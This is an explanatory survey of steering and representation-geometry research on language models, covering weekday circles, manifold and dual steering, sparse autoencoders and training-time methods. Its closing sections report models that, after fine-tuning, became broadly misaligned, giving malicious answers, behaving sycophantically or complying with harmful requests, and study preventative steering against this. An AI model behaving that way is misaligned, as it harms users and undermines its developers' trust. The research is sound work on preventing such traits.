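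To test steering, the team sampled 250 centroids or autoencoder directions for each setting and had the models continue the words "I think that". A language model rated each continuation for fluency and for how well it matched the description of the region or direction. The median score for centroids was about twice that for autoencoder directions in Gemma and about a third higher in Llama, except at layer 8. Centroids also beat the difference of means in most settings. Prompting and ReFT-r1, the best steering method in AxBench, did better than all three.

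The advantage came from matching the concept. Fluency was slightly lower, for example 0.86 for the 32,000-region model at Gemma's later layer, compared with 1.00 for the autoencoder. Each method was also tested on its own concepts, and a text about "emotions" may be easier to produce than one that fits a narrow autoencoder label. The team chose the best of 15 strengths for each concept on the same prompt it used for the final score, so the results may look better than they would on new prompts. Centroids still seem to be good targets for producing short texts on a broad topic.

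### How many regions?

The researcher chooses the number of regions in advance, along with the number of columns. Nobody knows the right number of regions. Using more makes each one narrower. More regions reconstructed activations more accurately, with most of the gain coming between 1,000 and 8,000 regions, but they didn't consistently improve steering.

A mixture model also assigns an activation to some region even if none fits it. Shafran and colleagues point out that this happens with kinds of text that were rare or missing in training, and that adding regions can't guarantee a good fit for such text. A large reconstruction error is a warning sign of a poor fit, so it would be sensible to check the error before steering towards the centroid of an assigned region.

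A region is often only a piece of a concept. The team took 670 regions from the 8,000-region models and asked a language model whether each one's three nearest neighbours shared its theme. At least one did in 61 per cent of cases, and all three did in 20 per cent. One neighbourhood contained separate regions for happiness, surprise and other emotions. Making a model less emotional would require finding all of them, because moving activations towards or away from a single centroid would affect only one. The list of regions also doesn't show how to get from one emotion to the next, which is why some researchers draw smooth curves through the centroids.

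## Concepts as curves and surfaces

A curve drawn in order through the centroids for the seven days of the week shows that Sunday comes just before Monday, which the centroids alone do not. The curve also gives a route from any day to any other. This route matters for steering because a straight line between two points on a curve leaves the curve.

### The weekday circle

If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, an activation can be moved from Monday to Thursday along a straight line or along the arc. The straight line has length 1.95, and its midpoint is 0.22 from the centre. The distances from that midpoint to the seven days range from 0.81 to 1.22, so it isn't close to any of them. The arc is longer, at 2.69, but it passes through Tuesday and Wednesday.

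In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels and colleagues found circles like this in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They grouped sparse autoencoder directions that had high cosine similarity, then rebuilt activations from one group at a time. In one of GPT-2's 1,000 groups, the weekdays lay around a circle in calendar order. Two other groups contained circles for the months and for the years of the twentieth century.

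A circle lies in a plane, so it could still represent two one-dimensional concepts that happen to appear together. To rule this out, the team checked whether some rotation of the axes would make the two coordinates independent. Latitude and longitude might be independent, since knowing one may tell you little about the other. On a unit circle, a horizontal coordinate of 1 means the vertical one must be 0, however you rotate the axes.

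The team then tested whether models use the circle, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of the 49 weekday questions correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. GPT-2 also has the circle but answered only 8 correctly. In Mistral and Llama, the researchers moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average value. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. When they also tried positions off the circle, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle around the circle's centre.

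The experiment shows that the model reads the starting day from the circle, but not how it adds. Adding two days is the same as turning the circle by 103 degrees, but the model may compute the sum another way. *Spokes, not a Ring* cites work by Feucht and colleagues, who found that Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition for cyclic concepts.

### How text statistics produce circles

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace these shapes to how often words appear near each other. Their theory covers simple word vectors, which depend only on such counts. For each pair of words, the training data determine a score, approximately

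score = log(P(both words near each other) / (P(first word) × P(second word)))

The score is zero if the words appear together as often as they would by chance. Training adjusts the vectors so that their dot products match the scores as closely as possible.

Take the four seasons, and suppose that the score is 1 for a season with itself, 0.5 for neighbouring seasons and 0 for opposite ones. These vectors have exactly the right dot products:

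| Season | Vector |
|---|---|
| Spring | (0.71, 0.71, 0) |
| Summer | (0.71, 0, 0.71) |
| Autumn | (0.71, −0.71, 0) |
| Winter | (0.71, 0, −0.71) |

The first number is the same for every season. The other two put the seasons at the corners of a square, in calendar order. The only input was a score that depends on how far apart two seasons are, not on which seasons they are.

Karkada and colleagues prove the general result. If x runs from −1 to 1 over the year, a month's coordinates are, up to an overall scale,

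a₁cos(πx), a₁sin(πx), a₂cos(2πx), a₂sin(2πx), …

The first two coordinates trace a circle once a year, the next two trace a smaller circle twice a year, and so on. In real text, the score falls off roughly exponentially with the interval between two months, which gives

aₙ = √(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²))

where a larger σ means a slower fall. For large σ, a₂ is about half of a₁ and a₃ about a third. The circle in the published pictures is therefore the largest part of a curve that also winds through other dimensions. Historical years don't wrap around, so they form an open curve with ripples.

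The predicted shapes closely matched word vectors trained on Wikipedia and the internal activations of large language models. The circle of months also remained in the word vectors when the team removed every sentence that mentioned two months together. Many other words, presumably including "snow", vary with the time of year, and their counts are enough to put the months in order.

This theory also explains why linear probes can read a year from a curved representation. A probe can add up the waves to approximate x, and each extra frequency makes the estimate more precise. So an accurate linear probe for dates or places is compatible with both the direction picture and the manifold picture.

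*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the mathematics to other symmetries. Its theory explains, among other things, a sphere on which language models represent celestial objects. If a circle can arise from word counts alone, finding one is weak evidence that the model computes with it. To test whether it does, researchers have to move activations along the circle.

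### Steering along a curve

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, did this in Llama 3.1 8B with questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" Their method has four steps:

1. Record the activation at layer 28 of 32 for each question and reduce it to 64 dimensions with principal component analysis. Then average over all questions with the same answer, which gives seven centroids.
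2. Fit a spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces, through the centroids in calendar order. Each point on the curve has a coordinate u that gives its position along it, and s(u) is the activation there.
3. Average the model's output probabilities over the same groups of questions, with one entry for each weekday and one for all other tokens. Fit a second curve through these averages.
4. Move along the first curve in 50 small steps, replacing the model's activation with each point in turn, and record the outputs.

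The second curve needs a measure of distance between probability distributions. The team used the Hellinger distance, which takes the square root of every probability first:

d(p, q) = ‖√p − √q‖ / √2

An output that is certain of Monday is at a distance of 1 from an output that is certain of Tuesday, and 0.54 from an even split between the two. The natural outputs also form a loop. When the answer is Friday, the model gives most of the probability to Friday and some to Thursday and Saturday, so neighbouring days have similar outputs.

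To get from activation h₀ to activation h₁, with coordinates u₀ and u₁ on the curve, straight-line steering uses the points

(1 − t)h₀ + t h₁

and manifold steering uses

s((1 − t)u₀ + t u₁)

with t rising from 0 to 1. Both formulas take a weighted average, one of the activations and the other of their positions along the curve.

Moving along the curve from Monday to Thursday shifted the probability steadily from Monday to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. On straight paths, the probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours. Near the middle of these paths, unrelated tokens sometimes became more probable than any single day.

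Wurgaft and colleagues measured how unnatural the outputs were by their distance from the nearest point on the output curve, averaged over the path. For this they used the Bhattacharyya distance:

d(p, q) = −log(sum of √(pᵢqᵢ) over all outcomes i)

This is zero for identical distributions and 0.35 between certainty about Monday and an even split between Monday and Tuesday.

They also ran the experiment in reverse. They chose a path along the output curve, such as from Thursday to Sunday, and searched for activations that would produce those outputs. If the model uses the activation curve, the search should find a path close to it. They scored the match with R², which is 1 for a perfect fit.

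The table gives results for four tasks, including questions about letters of the alphabet and people's ages. The correlations compare distances between pairs of activations with the corresponding distances along the output curve.

| | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, distance along the curve | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Correlation, straight-line distance | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
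| Departure from natural outputs, curve | 0.34 | 0.36 | 2.42 | 5.21 |
| Departure from natural outputs, straight line | 0.93 | 1.09 | 6.95 | 13.49 |
| Reverse test R², path found by the search | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| Reverse test R², straight line | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

On average, outputs along the straight line departed 2.8 times as far from natural outputs as those along the curve. Even on the curve, though, outputs for ages scored 5.21, which taken at face value means they had very little in common with the nearest natural ones. The ratio is therefore probably more informative than the score.

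The reverse test is the most interesting of the three, because the search could have found a very different set of activations with the same outputs. However, the team limited the search to 32 of the 64 dimensions in which they had fitted the curve, which excludes many of the unrelated solutions that an unrestricted search might have found.

Both kinds of path also end at the same centroid, so following the curve doesn't help someone who only wants the model to answer "Thursday". The curve's advantage is at intermediate points, so it matters most when the target is an intermediate value.

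### A grid and a hill

In a second set of experiments, each square of a 5 × 5 grid held an arbitrary ordinary word, and the prompt listed the words visited on a long random walk across the grid. After enough steps, Llama's activations for the words formed a curved sheet with the layout of the grid, and the model predicted that the next word would come from a neighbouring square. The words have no such relationship in normal text, so word counts in the training data can't explain the layout.

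Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a two-dimensional surface instead of the spline. Distances along it had a correlation of 0.99 with distances along the matching surface of outputs, compared with 0.90 for straight-line distances. Steering along one coordinate of the surface moved the prediction up or down the grid with almost no horizontal change, while steering along the other moved it horizontally with almost no vertical change. Straight-line steering again made the prediction jump.

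The paper also reports that, in Goodfire's model of a car in a valley, distances along the activation curve had a correlation of 0.99 with distances along the output curve, compared with 0.06 for straight-line distances. The activation curve folds back on itself, so the activations for the wall at one end of the valley and the goal at the other are close together.

The 0.99 is weaker evidence than it looks because both distances come from the same activations. The researchers computed the "output distribution" over positions by comparing the activation with the average activation for each position. The model's predicted images are better evidence, since they stayed clear only on the curved path.

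### Is there anything between Monday and Tuesday?

A spline has a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday whether or not the model ever produces that activation. *Spokes, not a Ring*, by researchers outside the group that developed manifold steering, tests whether these in-between points mean anything. Its main results are for the same model, Llama 3.1 8B.

The effect of steering depended on the layer. At layer 28, close to the output, moving steadily around the ring changed the predictions fairly smoothly, as Wurgaft and colleagues had found. At layer 2, the predictions hardly changed near each day, then changed quickly between days. The researchers also measured how strongly small changes at layer 2 affected layer 28, at points on, inside and outside the ring. These changes had the least effect along seven spokes running outwards through the days. This looks more like seven stable regions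 than one continuous scale. The scores of the weekday tokens accounted for much of the pattern, but a weaker version remained after the researchers excluded those scores.

The time of day is the obvious candidate for a value between two days. Engels and colleagues found that "very early" and "very late" move a weekday's activation towards the previous and the next day. *Spokes, not a Ring* confirms the shift but finds it is at most 6.3 degrees for clock times, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of a similar size. To test whether the model uses the shift, the researchers steered its activations on prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway to a neighbouring day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Adding a vector of the same length that pointed from early to late, but away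 from the ring, changed it by one to two hours.

Uncertainty is another candidate. As the wording of prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" became less certain, activations moved inwards along one day's spoke rather than along the arc. When the two days were equally likely, activations were 21 to 27 per cent closer to the centre than when the prompt was certain.

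Finally, the paper examines nearly 50,000 excerpts from web pages, each ending in a day of the week. Activations for the same day typically lay 0.65 times the ring's radius from their average. Most of this scatter came from the preceding text, which shifted all seven days by about the same amount. After the researchers subtracted this common shift, the scatter fell to 0.23 times the radius and seven separate clusters appeared.

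The common shift has a practical consequence. Replacing an activation with s(u) also removes the shift that comes from the context. *Spokes, not a Ring* instead adds the displacement from the current day's centroid c to the new point on the curve:

h′ = h + s(u) − c

For weekdays, the circular order is real, but the arcs between the days seem to be empty. The paper describes weekdays as an unusually discrete concept and leaves continuous ones such as colour for future work, so it would be premature to extend its conclusion to every fitted curve.

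### Steering as a choice of distance

Wurgaft and colleagues draw a general conclusion from their experiments, which is that steering means choosing a measure of distance in activation space and then taking the shortest path. If a path passes through the points h(t), its length is

length = ∫ √(h′(t)ᵀ G(h(t)) h′(t)) dt

Here h′(t) is the direction and speed of travel, and the matrix G determines the length of a small step, which can depend on position. The paper compares three choices of G.

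**Flat distance** uses the identity matrix, G = I. A given step has the same length everywhere, so the shortest path is a straight line and the method is ordinary additive steering.

**Density-based distance** makes steps cheap where the model's activations are common and expensive where they are rare:

G(h) = I / (α × density(h) + β)

The positive constants α and β set the range of weights applied to the length of each step. Suppose α is 1, β is 0.01, and the density is 1 on the weekday circle and 0 elsewhere. A step on the circle then has a weight of about 1, and a step off it has a weight of about 10. The arc from Monday to Thursday has a weighted length of about 2.7 and the straight line about 19, so the arc is now the shorter path.

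**Output-based distance** measures how much a step changes the model's predictions:

G(h) = J(h)ᵀ g J(h) + εI

J(h) is a table of how quickly each output changes with each coordinate of the activation, and g measures distance between outputs. The small constant ε ensures that every step has a length greater than zero. For example, a unit step along a coordinate has a length of about 2 if it moves the output by 2, and almost 0 if it doesn't affect the output.

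The claim is that the density-based and output-based distances give nearly the same paths, because activations and outputs reflect the same underlying concept. The experiments use the spline as a proxy for the density-based path and the reverse search as a proxy for the output-based one. The evidence is good for weekdays, months and letters near the end of the network, and weaker for ages.

The empty arcs in *Spokes, not a Ring* are a problem for the density-based version. If activations form seven clusters, the gaps between the days have low density, as the middle of the ring does, and a path through them should be heavily penalized. The spline simply assumes that the penalty in the gaps is small. It may still be a better route than a line through the middle of the ring, but the data alone don't establish that.

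### Steering a belief about numbers

An average can take any value in a range, which makes it a better test of a continuous curve. *The Shape of Beliefs* gives Llama-3.2-1B a long list of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely match the distribution, so researchers can read a mean and standard deviation directly from its prediction.

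With the standard deviation fixed at 100, the activations for means from 300 to 700 lay along a smooth curve. The researchers tried to shift the model's prediction from a mean of 300 to a mean of 500 by changing its activations. When they added half the difference between the centroids for 700 and 300, the predictions became much too spread out. Moving the activations along a spline through the centroids for the intermediate means kept the standard deviation much closer to 100.

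A single linear direction for the mean also did not work equally well along the whole curve. A probe trained to distinguish means of 300 and 350 became less accurate on pairs further along. Separate probes for each mean worked very well, and the researchers could estimate the probe for 350 from those for 300 and 400. Steering with smoothly changing probe directions preserved the standard deviation too, but only for means between about 300 and 500.

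A wide spread can be natural. In another experiment, the researchers switched the numbers in the prompt from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700. The model's predicted mean adjusted quickly, but its predictions spread out and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. So when the evidence changes, the model on its own leaves the curve for a standard deviation of 100. The spline is still the right path for changing only the mean.

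### In which coordinates is a straight path right?

Even at the last layer, where the model's final vector λ directly determines the probabilities, there are two natural ways to draw a straight line. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park and colleagues call them primal and dual. The primal line averages the final vectors, and the probability of each token y, before rescaling so that everything adds up to 1, is

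p₀(y)^(1 − t) × p₁(y)^t

The dual line averages the probabilities themselves:

(1 − t) × p₀(y) + t × p₁(y)

Suppose one text makes "Paris" likely, another makes "Berlin" likely, and "the" is possible after both:

| | Paris | Berlin | the |
|---|---|---|---|
| First text | 80% | 1% | 19% |
| Second text | 1% | 80% | 19% |
| Primal midpoint | 24% | 24% | 52% |
| Dual midpoint | 40.5% | 40.5% | 19% |

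The primal midpoint favours tokens that fit both texts, like a logical AND, while the dual midpoint keeps tokens that fit either text, like an OR. Park and colleagues saw the same contrast in real models. In an image model, the primal midpoint between "a black dog" and "a white dog" favoured a picture of a black-and-white dog.

These formulas make the spread in *The Shape of Beliefs* more puzzling. Adding a vector at the last layer follows the primal line. For two perfect normal distributions with means of 300 and 700 and standard deviations of 100, and ignoring the model's final rescaling step, the midpoint of that line is exactly normal with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. Averaging the two distributions' probabilities would instead give a standard deviation of 224, which would explain the spread.

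One possible explanation is that the model's predictions have heavier tails than a normal distribution. In the distribution centred on 300, the number 700 should be about 3,000 times less probable than 300. If the model makes it only 100 times less probable, and makes the same error for 300 in the distribution centred on 700, then at the primal midpoint 300 and 700 are each about three-quarters as probable as 500, and the distribution is nearly flat. Tiny errors in the probabilities of unlikely numbers could therefore cause a large error halfway along the line.

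Park and colleagues also use the dual coordinates for steering. The dual position φ(λ) of a final vector is the average of all the token vectors γ, weighted by their current probabilities. Their method, dual steering, adds a probe's weights β to this average instead of to λ:

φ(λ′) = φ(λ) + tβ

There is usually no simple formula for λ′, so the method takes many small steps, each of which solves

Cov(γ) Δλ = εβ

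This resembles multiplying by C⁻¹ in the team's earlier work, except that Cov(γ) weights tokens by their current probabilities, so it changes from text to text. Like the output-based G, Cov(γ) determines how much a small step changes the predictions.

The paper proves that, among all final vectors with a given probe reading, dual steering picks the one whose predictions differ least from the original ones in Kullback–Leibler divergence. For example, steering from male to female after "He is my" should move probability from "father" to "mother" without changing the probability of "friend". Proving that unrelated words stay as close as possible to their original probabilities requires the further assumption that the concept separates cleanly from everything else.

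In Gemma-3-4B, the researchers steered a text ending in "build and" towards third-person verbs. Plain addition of the probe put a lot of probability on the unrelated word "to" on the way, while dual steering moved probability directly from words like "maintain" to "maintains". Dual steering also preserved unrelated outputs better in most of the paper's other tests. Plain addition often worked well too when the vector was the difference between mean final vectors, which fits the earlier distinction between vectors for reading a concept and vectors for writing it.

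Dual steering can fail when the model puts nearly all the probability on a few words. If only "father" and "uncle" have significant probability, their covariance contains no information about how to reach "mother", and the equation may have no solution. The researchers add a small multiple of the identity matrix to the covariance, which first makes the predictions less certain and then lets the method continue. All the experiments used the last layer, and nobody has yet worked out which coordinates are right for the middle layers, where most steering takes place.

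### How sparse autoencoders break up a curve

Sparse autoencoders can hide a curve by covering it with separate directions, as in Goodfire's rhyme example. The training penalty encourages this because it grows with the total amount of the directions used, and adding directions along the curve can lower that total. For example, an autoencoder that can only add positive amounts of its directions might represent points on a circle of radius 1. With four directions at right angles, a point halfway between two neighbouring directions needs 0.71 of each, for a total of 1.41. The total falls to 1.08 with 8 evenly spaced directions and to 1.01 with 24.

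A common form of the penalty is proportional to this total, so extra directions lower the training loss even though two are enough to describe the plane. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) shows autoencoders with 4, 8 and 24 directions covering a circle in this way, and warns that autoencoders may use directions on the circle that could have represented rarer concepts.

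Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish several ways an autoencoder can represent a curve. It captures the curve if one small group of directions is enough to rebuild every point on it. It shatters the curve if different directions respond to different stretches. Dilution falls between these two: many redundant directions respond to overlapping stretches and to other things.

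Autoencoders trained on artificial data, made by adding together points from known curves and surfaces, captured those shapes best when about four directions were active at once. The shapes shattered with fewer active directions and became diluted with more. Autoencoders trained on a real language model mostly showed dilution.

This could explain why steering with a single autoencoder direction often works badly. A direction that responds to one stretch of a curve usually points off the curve, so adding more of it doesn't move the activation to the next stretch. It could also explain why two training runs give different lists of directions, since there are many equally good ways to divide a circle into stretches.

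An autoencoder that rebuilds activations accurately must still preserve the curve they form, and Engels and colleagues recovered the weekday circle by grouping similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues find that similarity isn't always enough. They group directions that are active together unusually often or unusually rarely, which recovered the known shapes in the artificial data and found new ones in a language model. They still call this an unreliable stopgap, because many directions respond to several things at once.

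### Traits without a known order

To use manifold steering, a researcher must know the concept's possible values and their order in advance, and must have prompts for each value. Weekdays, letters and ages meet these conditions, and the model's answer to each question is one of the values. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that they chose simple cases, and they list refusal, sycophancy and persuasion among the concepts that remain to be tested.

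Manifold steering is hard to extend to concepts such as honesty. Most honesty data sets have two labels, honest and dishonest, which give two centroids. The smoothest curve through two points is a straight line, so with those labels manifold steering reduces to the difference of means. Fitting a curve would require texts with several degrees of honesty, but it isn't clear that honesty has a single scale, since a half-truth, a confident guess and a polite evasion may differ in kind. Honesty also depends on the whole reply, whereas the weekday experiments measured the probabilities of a single token.

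A convincing test would fit the curve to activations for some degrees of honesty and check whether activations for the others fall on it. It would then steer at an early or middle layer and check whether the replies change gradually. The layer matters because smooth changes close to the output are weak evidence, as the weekday results showed. Until someone runs this test, there is little reason to expect a curve to control honesty better than a single vector does.

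## Shaping the geometry during training

All the methods so far search a finished model for a concept. If the search finds only part of the concept, an edit based on that part leaves the rest in place, and researchers have no general way to prove that a search was complete. They could avoid the search by deciding before training where the model will represent the concept. Shaping a model during training may also be easier than editing it afterwards. *Selective regularization for alignment-focused representation engineering*, a forum post, cites evidence that networks settle their internal connections early in training and become harder to reshape later.

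Most of the evidence for choosing a location in advance comes from tiny networks that process colours. With language models, researchers have usually taken the less ambitious approach of finding a direction in a trained model in the ordinary way, then using it to limit what further training adds.

### Anchoring red on a sphere

In *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) trained autoencoders, which are networks that compress an input into a few numbers, called the activation, and then reconstruct the input from them. The inputs were colours, written as amounts of red, green and blue between 0 and 1. Pure red is (1, 0, 0) and cyan is (0, 1, 1). In the simplest version, the activation had four numbers. They aimed to place red at v = (1, 0, 0, 0) and let the network arrange the other colours.

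The network first rescales each activation z to length 1:

ẑ = z / ‖z‖

All activations then lie on a sphere, and the dot product of any two is their cosine. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus several weighted penalties. One of them spreads the activations out. It is the average, over all pairs in a training batch, of

(ẑᵢ · ẑⱼ)¹⁰⁰

Because the exponent is large, the penalty affects only pairs that nearly coincide or are nearly opposite. A pair with a cosine of 0.99 has a penalty of 0.37, while a pair with a cosine of 0.9 has a penalty of less than 0.0001.

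The anchor penalty applies only to examples with the label "red":

1 − ẑ · v

This is 0 if the activation is exactly at v, 1 if it is perpendicular to v and 2 if it is opposite. For a concept that needs more than one dimension, a subspace penalty sums the squared coordinates outside the dimensions set aside for it. Fraser and Wielopolski used this in some networks to keep vivid colours in the first two dimensions, where the colours formed a wheel.

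Two further penalties keep a dimension free for red. They apply to every example, so they need no labels:

sum of ẑₖ² over the reserved dimensions k

max(0, −ẑ · v)

The first discourages any use of the reserved dimension, and the second discourages activations on the side opposite red. Both also push red away, so they are strong at the start, to clear the dimension, and the anchor has more influence later. The researchers found no fixed weights that worked in any of their experiments, so they adjusted the schedules by hand while watching the layout develop.

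### What 83 labels means

The labels were deliberately unreliable. Each time a colour came up in training, it received the label "red" with probability

0.08 × [r(1 − g/2 − b/2)]⁸

where r, g and b are its amounts of red, green and blue. Pure red got the label 8 per cent of the time, and an orange of (1, 0.5, 0) got it 0.8 per cent of the time. On average, 83 of the 96,064 training samples had the label, or about 0.09 per cent.

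The task was easier than that percentage suggests. The training set contained only 512 colours, so each one came up about 188 times, and pure red would have received the label about 15 times. A language model is unlikely to see the same sentence that often.

### Suppressing red and deleting it

With red in a known place, the researchers could remove it without first looking for it. They tried two ways. Suppression subtracts the projection on v while the network runs, as in ordinary removal, but only when the projection is positive. An activation exactly at v becomes zero. If the decoder, the half of the network that reconstructs the colour, then outputs a medium grey of (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the mean squared error for pure red is

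((1 − 0.5)² + (0 − 0.5)² + (0 − 0.5)²) / 3 = 0.25

Deletion permanently sets to zero the weights that write to the first dimension and the weights that read from it. The dimension is removed before the activation is rescaled to length 1, so the result is different. Suppose red's activation is (0.98, 0.10, 0.10, 0.14). Deletion leaves (0, 0.10, 0.10, 0.14), and rescaling turns this into (0, 0.50, 0.50, 0.70), a full-length activation that may represent an unrelated colour. If the output is a random colour, the expected error is 1/3.

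The table gives the increase in error for two networks, "anchored" and "isolated". Only the isolated one had penalties to keep other colours away from red's dimension.

| Colour | Anchored, suppression | Anchored, deletion | Isolated, suppression | Isolated, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Cyan | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Lime, purple, black, grey, white | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

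The errors for red are close to the predictions. The measured 0.28 is above the 0.25 that Fraser and Wielopolski call a theoretical bound, but 0.25 is an estimate that assumes a grey output.

Deleting red from the anchored network also destroyed cyan, because the anchor fixes only one end of red's dimension. Cyan is opposite red on the colour wheel, so if red is near (1, 0, 0, 0), a network that arranges hues in a circle will put cyan near (−1, 0, 0, 0). Cyan's other coordinates are then as small as red's, and deletion sends it to an equally arbitrary place. Lime has large coordinates in other dimensions, so it hardly moves. Elhage and colleagues' toy networks had similarly saved space by storing two features as opposite directions. Suppression spared cyan only because the rule ignores negative projections.

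The colour-wheel penalty wasn't the whole cause, since deletion also raised cyan's error by 0.25 in a network trained without that penalty. Deletion didn't affect cyan in the isolated network, but the extra penalties may not fully explain this, because that network also had a fifth dimension and different hidden layers.

The researchers also confined vivid colours to a plane, without anchoring red, and then deleted both of its dimensions. Errors for all the vivid colours in their table rose sharply, to between 0.16 and 0.33, while those for black, grey and white did not change. So the approach can work for a concept that forms a circle if enough dimensions are reserved for it.

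### The best of sixty runs

Each experiment consisted of 60 training runs with different random starting points. The researchers measured selectivity as the R² between each colour's error and a power of its similarity to red, using their own similarity formula. They shortlisted the runs with the best trade-offs between selectivity, reconstruction and layout, then picked the most selective. The table above describes those models.

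For suppression, the choice hardly mattered, because R² was 0.99 in the chosen model and averaged 0.95, with a spread of 0.02. For deletion from an isolated network, R² was 0.98 in the chosen model but averaged 0.86, with a spread of 0.15, so some runs must have been much less selective than the table indicates. Picking the best of 60 runs is practical with a network this small, but not with a large language model.

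### Adding a trait so that the model doesn't learn it

Fine-tuning can teach a language model more than its developers intend. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write code with hidden security flaws, and it became broadly misaligned, giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

In 2025, Anthropic introduced persona vectors, difference-of-means vectors for character traits such as sycophancy. An automated pipeline makes them from a description of the trait. Ordinary steering subtracts such a vector from a finished model's activations. Preventative steering instead adds the vector for the unwanted trait throughout fine-tuning and stops adding it when training ends.

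It sounds backwards, but a one-dimensional example shows how it could work. Let p be the model's own projection on the "evil" direction, and let ε be the amount the vector adds. Suppose the training data are easiest to predict when the total is 6, so that the loss is

½(p + ε − 6)²

The model starts at p = 1. Without steering, training raises p to 6. If the vector adds 5, the total is already 6, so p stays at 1. If it adds 8, the total is 9, so training lowers p to −2 to bring the total back to 6. Removing the vector then leaves the model less evil than it was before fine-tuning.

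The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the usual explanation, that with the vector added, the model doesn't need to move along the direction to fit the data. This corresponds to adding exactly 5, but the experiments look more like adding 8.

Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on cruel, manipulative replies. During training they added the "evil" vector at layer 20, at every token. They then removed it and had a language model score the new replies from 0 to 100 for evil. The score was 91.7 without steering, and 63.3, 33.3 and 2.8 with steering at strengths of 1, 2 and 9. A random vector of the same length gave almost no protection, so the effect didn't come from the model learning to be evil only when its activations were disturbed.

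Adding the vector made the training text easier to predict only up to a strength of about 1. At strength 2, the prediction error was higher than without the vector, and the gradient had changed sign, so training pushed the model away from evil. After training, the model's own activations were less far along the "evil" direction than before fine-tuning, as in the example where p falls to −2. Preventative steering could also reduce a trait a model already had. When the team continued training an evil model on evil data, steering lowered its final score by 61 points.

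The direction of the gradient before fine-tuning also partly predicted which vectors would work. It correctly indicated that the "evil" vector would protect against sycophancy but that the "sycophancy" vector would not protect against evil. However, the same test suggested that steering would protect against hallucination, and steering lowered that score only from 99.3 to 86.0.

### What else changes

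To test whether preventative steering blocks harmless learning, Grant and colleagues rewrote the evil training replies in capital letters. An ideal defence would produce a harmless model that writes in capitals. The fine-tuned model's replies were 99 per cent capitals without steering, but only 51 per cent at strength 2. Stronger settings blocked the capitals along with nearly all the evil. Preventative steering seems to suppress some of the other things a model would learn from the same data.

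Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, studied how this steering affects refusals. They fine-tuned three models on data showing sycophancy or hallucination and varied the steering strength from 0 to 3. The table shows how often the models complied with the harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard test, and how much of the trait remained at strength 3. After fine-tuning without steering, the trait was at 89 to 100 per cent.

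| Trait | Model | Harmful compliance at 0 | Harmful compliance at 3 | Trait left at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |
| Sycophancy | Llama-3.1-8B | 8.2% | 11.9% | 27.9% |
| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | 14% | 59.8% |
| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5-14B | 48% | 48% | 76.4% |

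The hallucination vector affected harmful compliance more than hallucination. Fine-tuning on the hallucination data seems to have weakened refusals, so steering may mostly have prevented that damage. The sycophancy vector had smaller and less consistent effects. On Qwen2.5-14B, compliance didn't change on HarmBench but rose from 42 to 59 per cent on XSTest, another set of unsafe prompts.

Scores on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, varied by at most 2.1 percentage points as the strength changed. A developer who had checked only knowledge and coherence would have missed all of this. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the small differences may be noise, but the large falls for hallucination appeared in all three models.

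### Fine-tuning with a concept removed

Casademunt and colleagues (2025) took the opposite approach with concept ablation fine-tuning, or CAFT. They removed the unwanted concept from the activations throughout fine-tuning and stopped removing it afterwards. If the columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors that span the concept's subspace, the edit is

h′ = h − VVᵀh

This is ordinary projection removal, but doing it during training also changes what the model can learn. The later layers never receive the removed component, so fine-tuning can't teach them to respond to it. The same projection applies to the gradient passed back to the earlier layers. With the politeness direction (0.6, 0.8), a gradient of (1, 2) becomes (−0.32, 0.24), which has no component along politeness, so the earlier layers receive no direct signal to produce more or less of that component. When the developers switch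 the removal off, the original component returns, but the model hasn't been trained to use it for the new task.

*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared CAFT with preventative steering and other methods in nine experiments on models from five families. In each experiment, the training data taught both a wanted trait and an unwanted one. For example, one data set gave reckless advice about extreme sports in French, and the goal was for the model to learn to answer in French without becoming misaligned.

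On average, CAFT had a worse trade-off than preventative steering between learning the wanted trait and avoiding the unwanted one, though the results varied greatly between experiments and the confidence intervals were wide. The team's own method replaces the steering vector with an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained to produce the unwanted trait. They attach the adapter during fine-tuning and then discard it. This method did somewhat better on average, but the versions that suppressed the unwanted trait most also tended to lose more of the wanted one.

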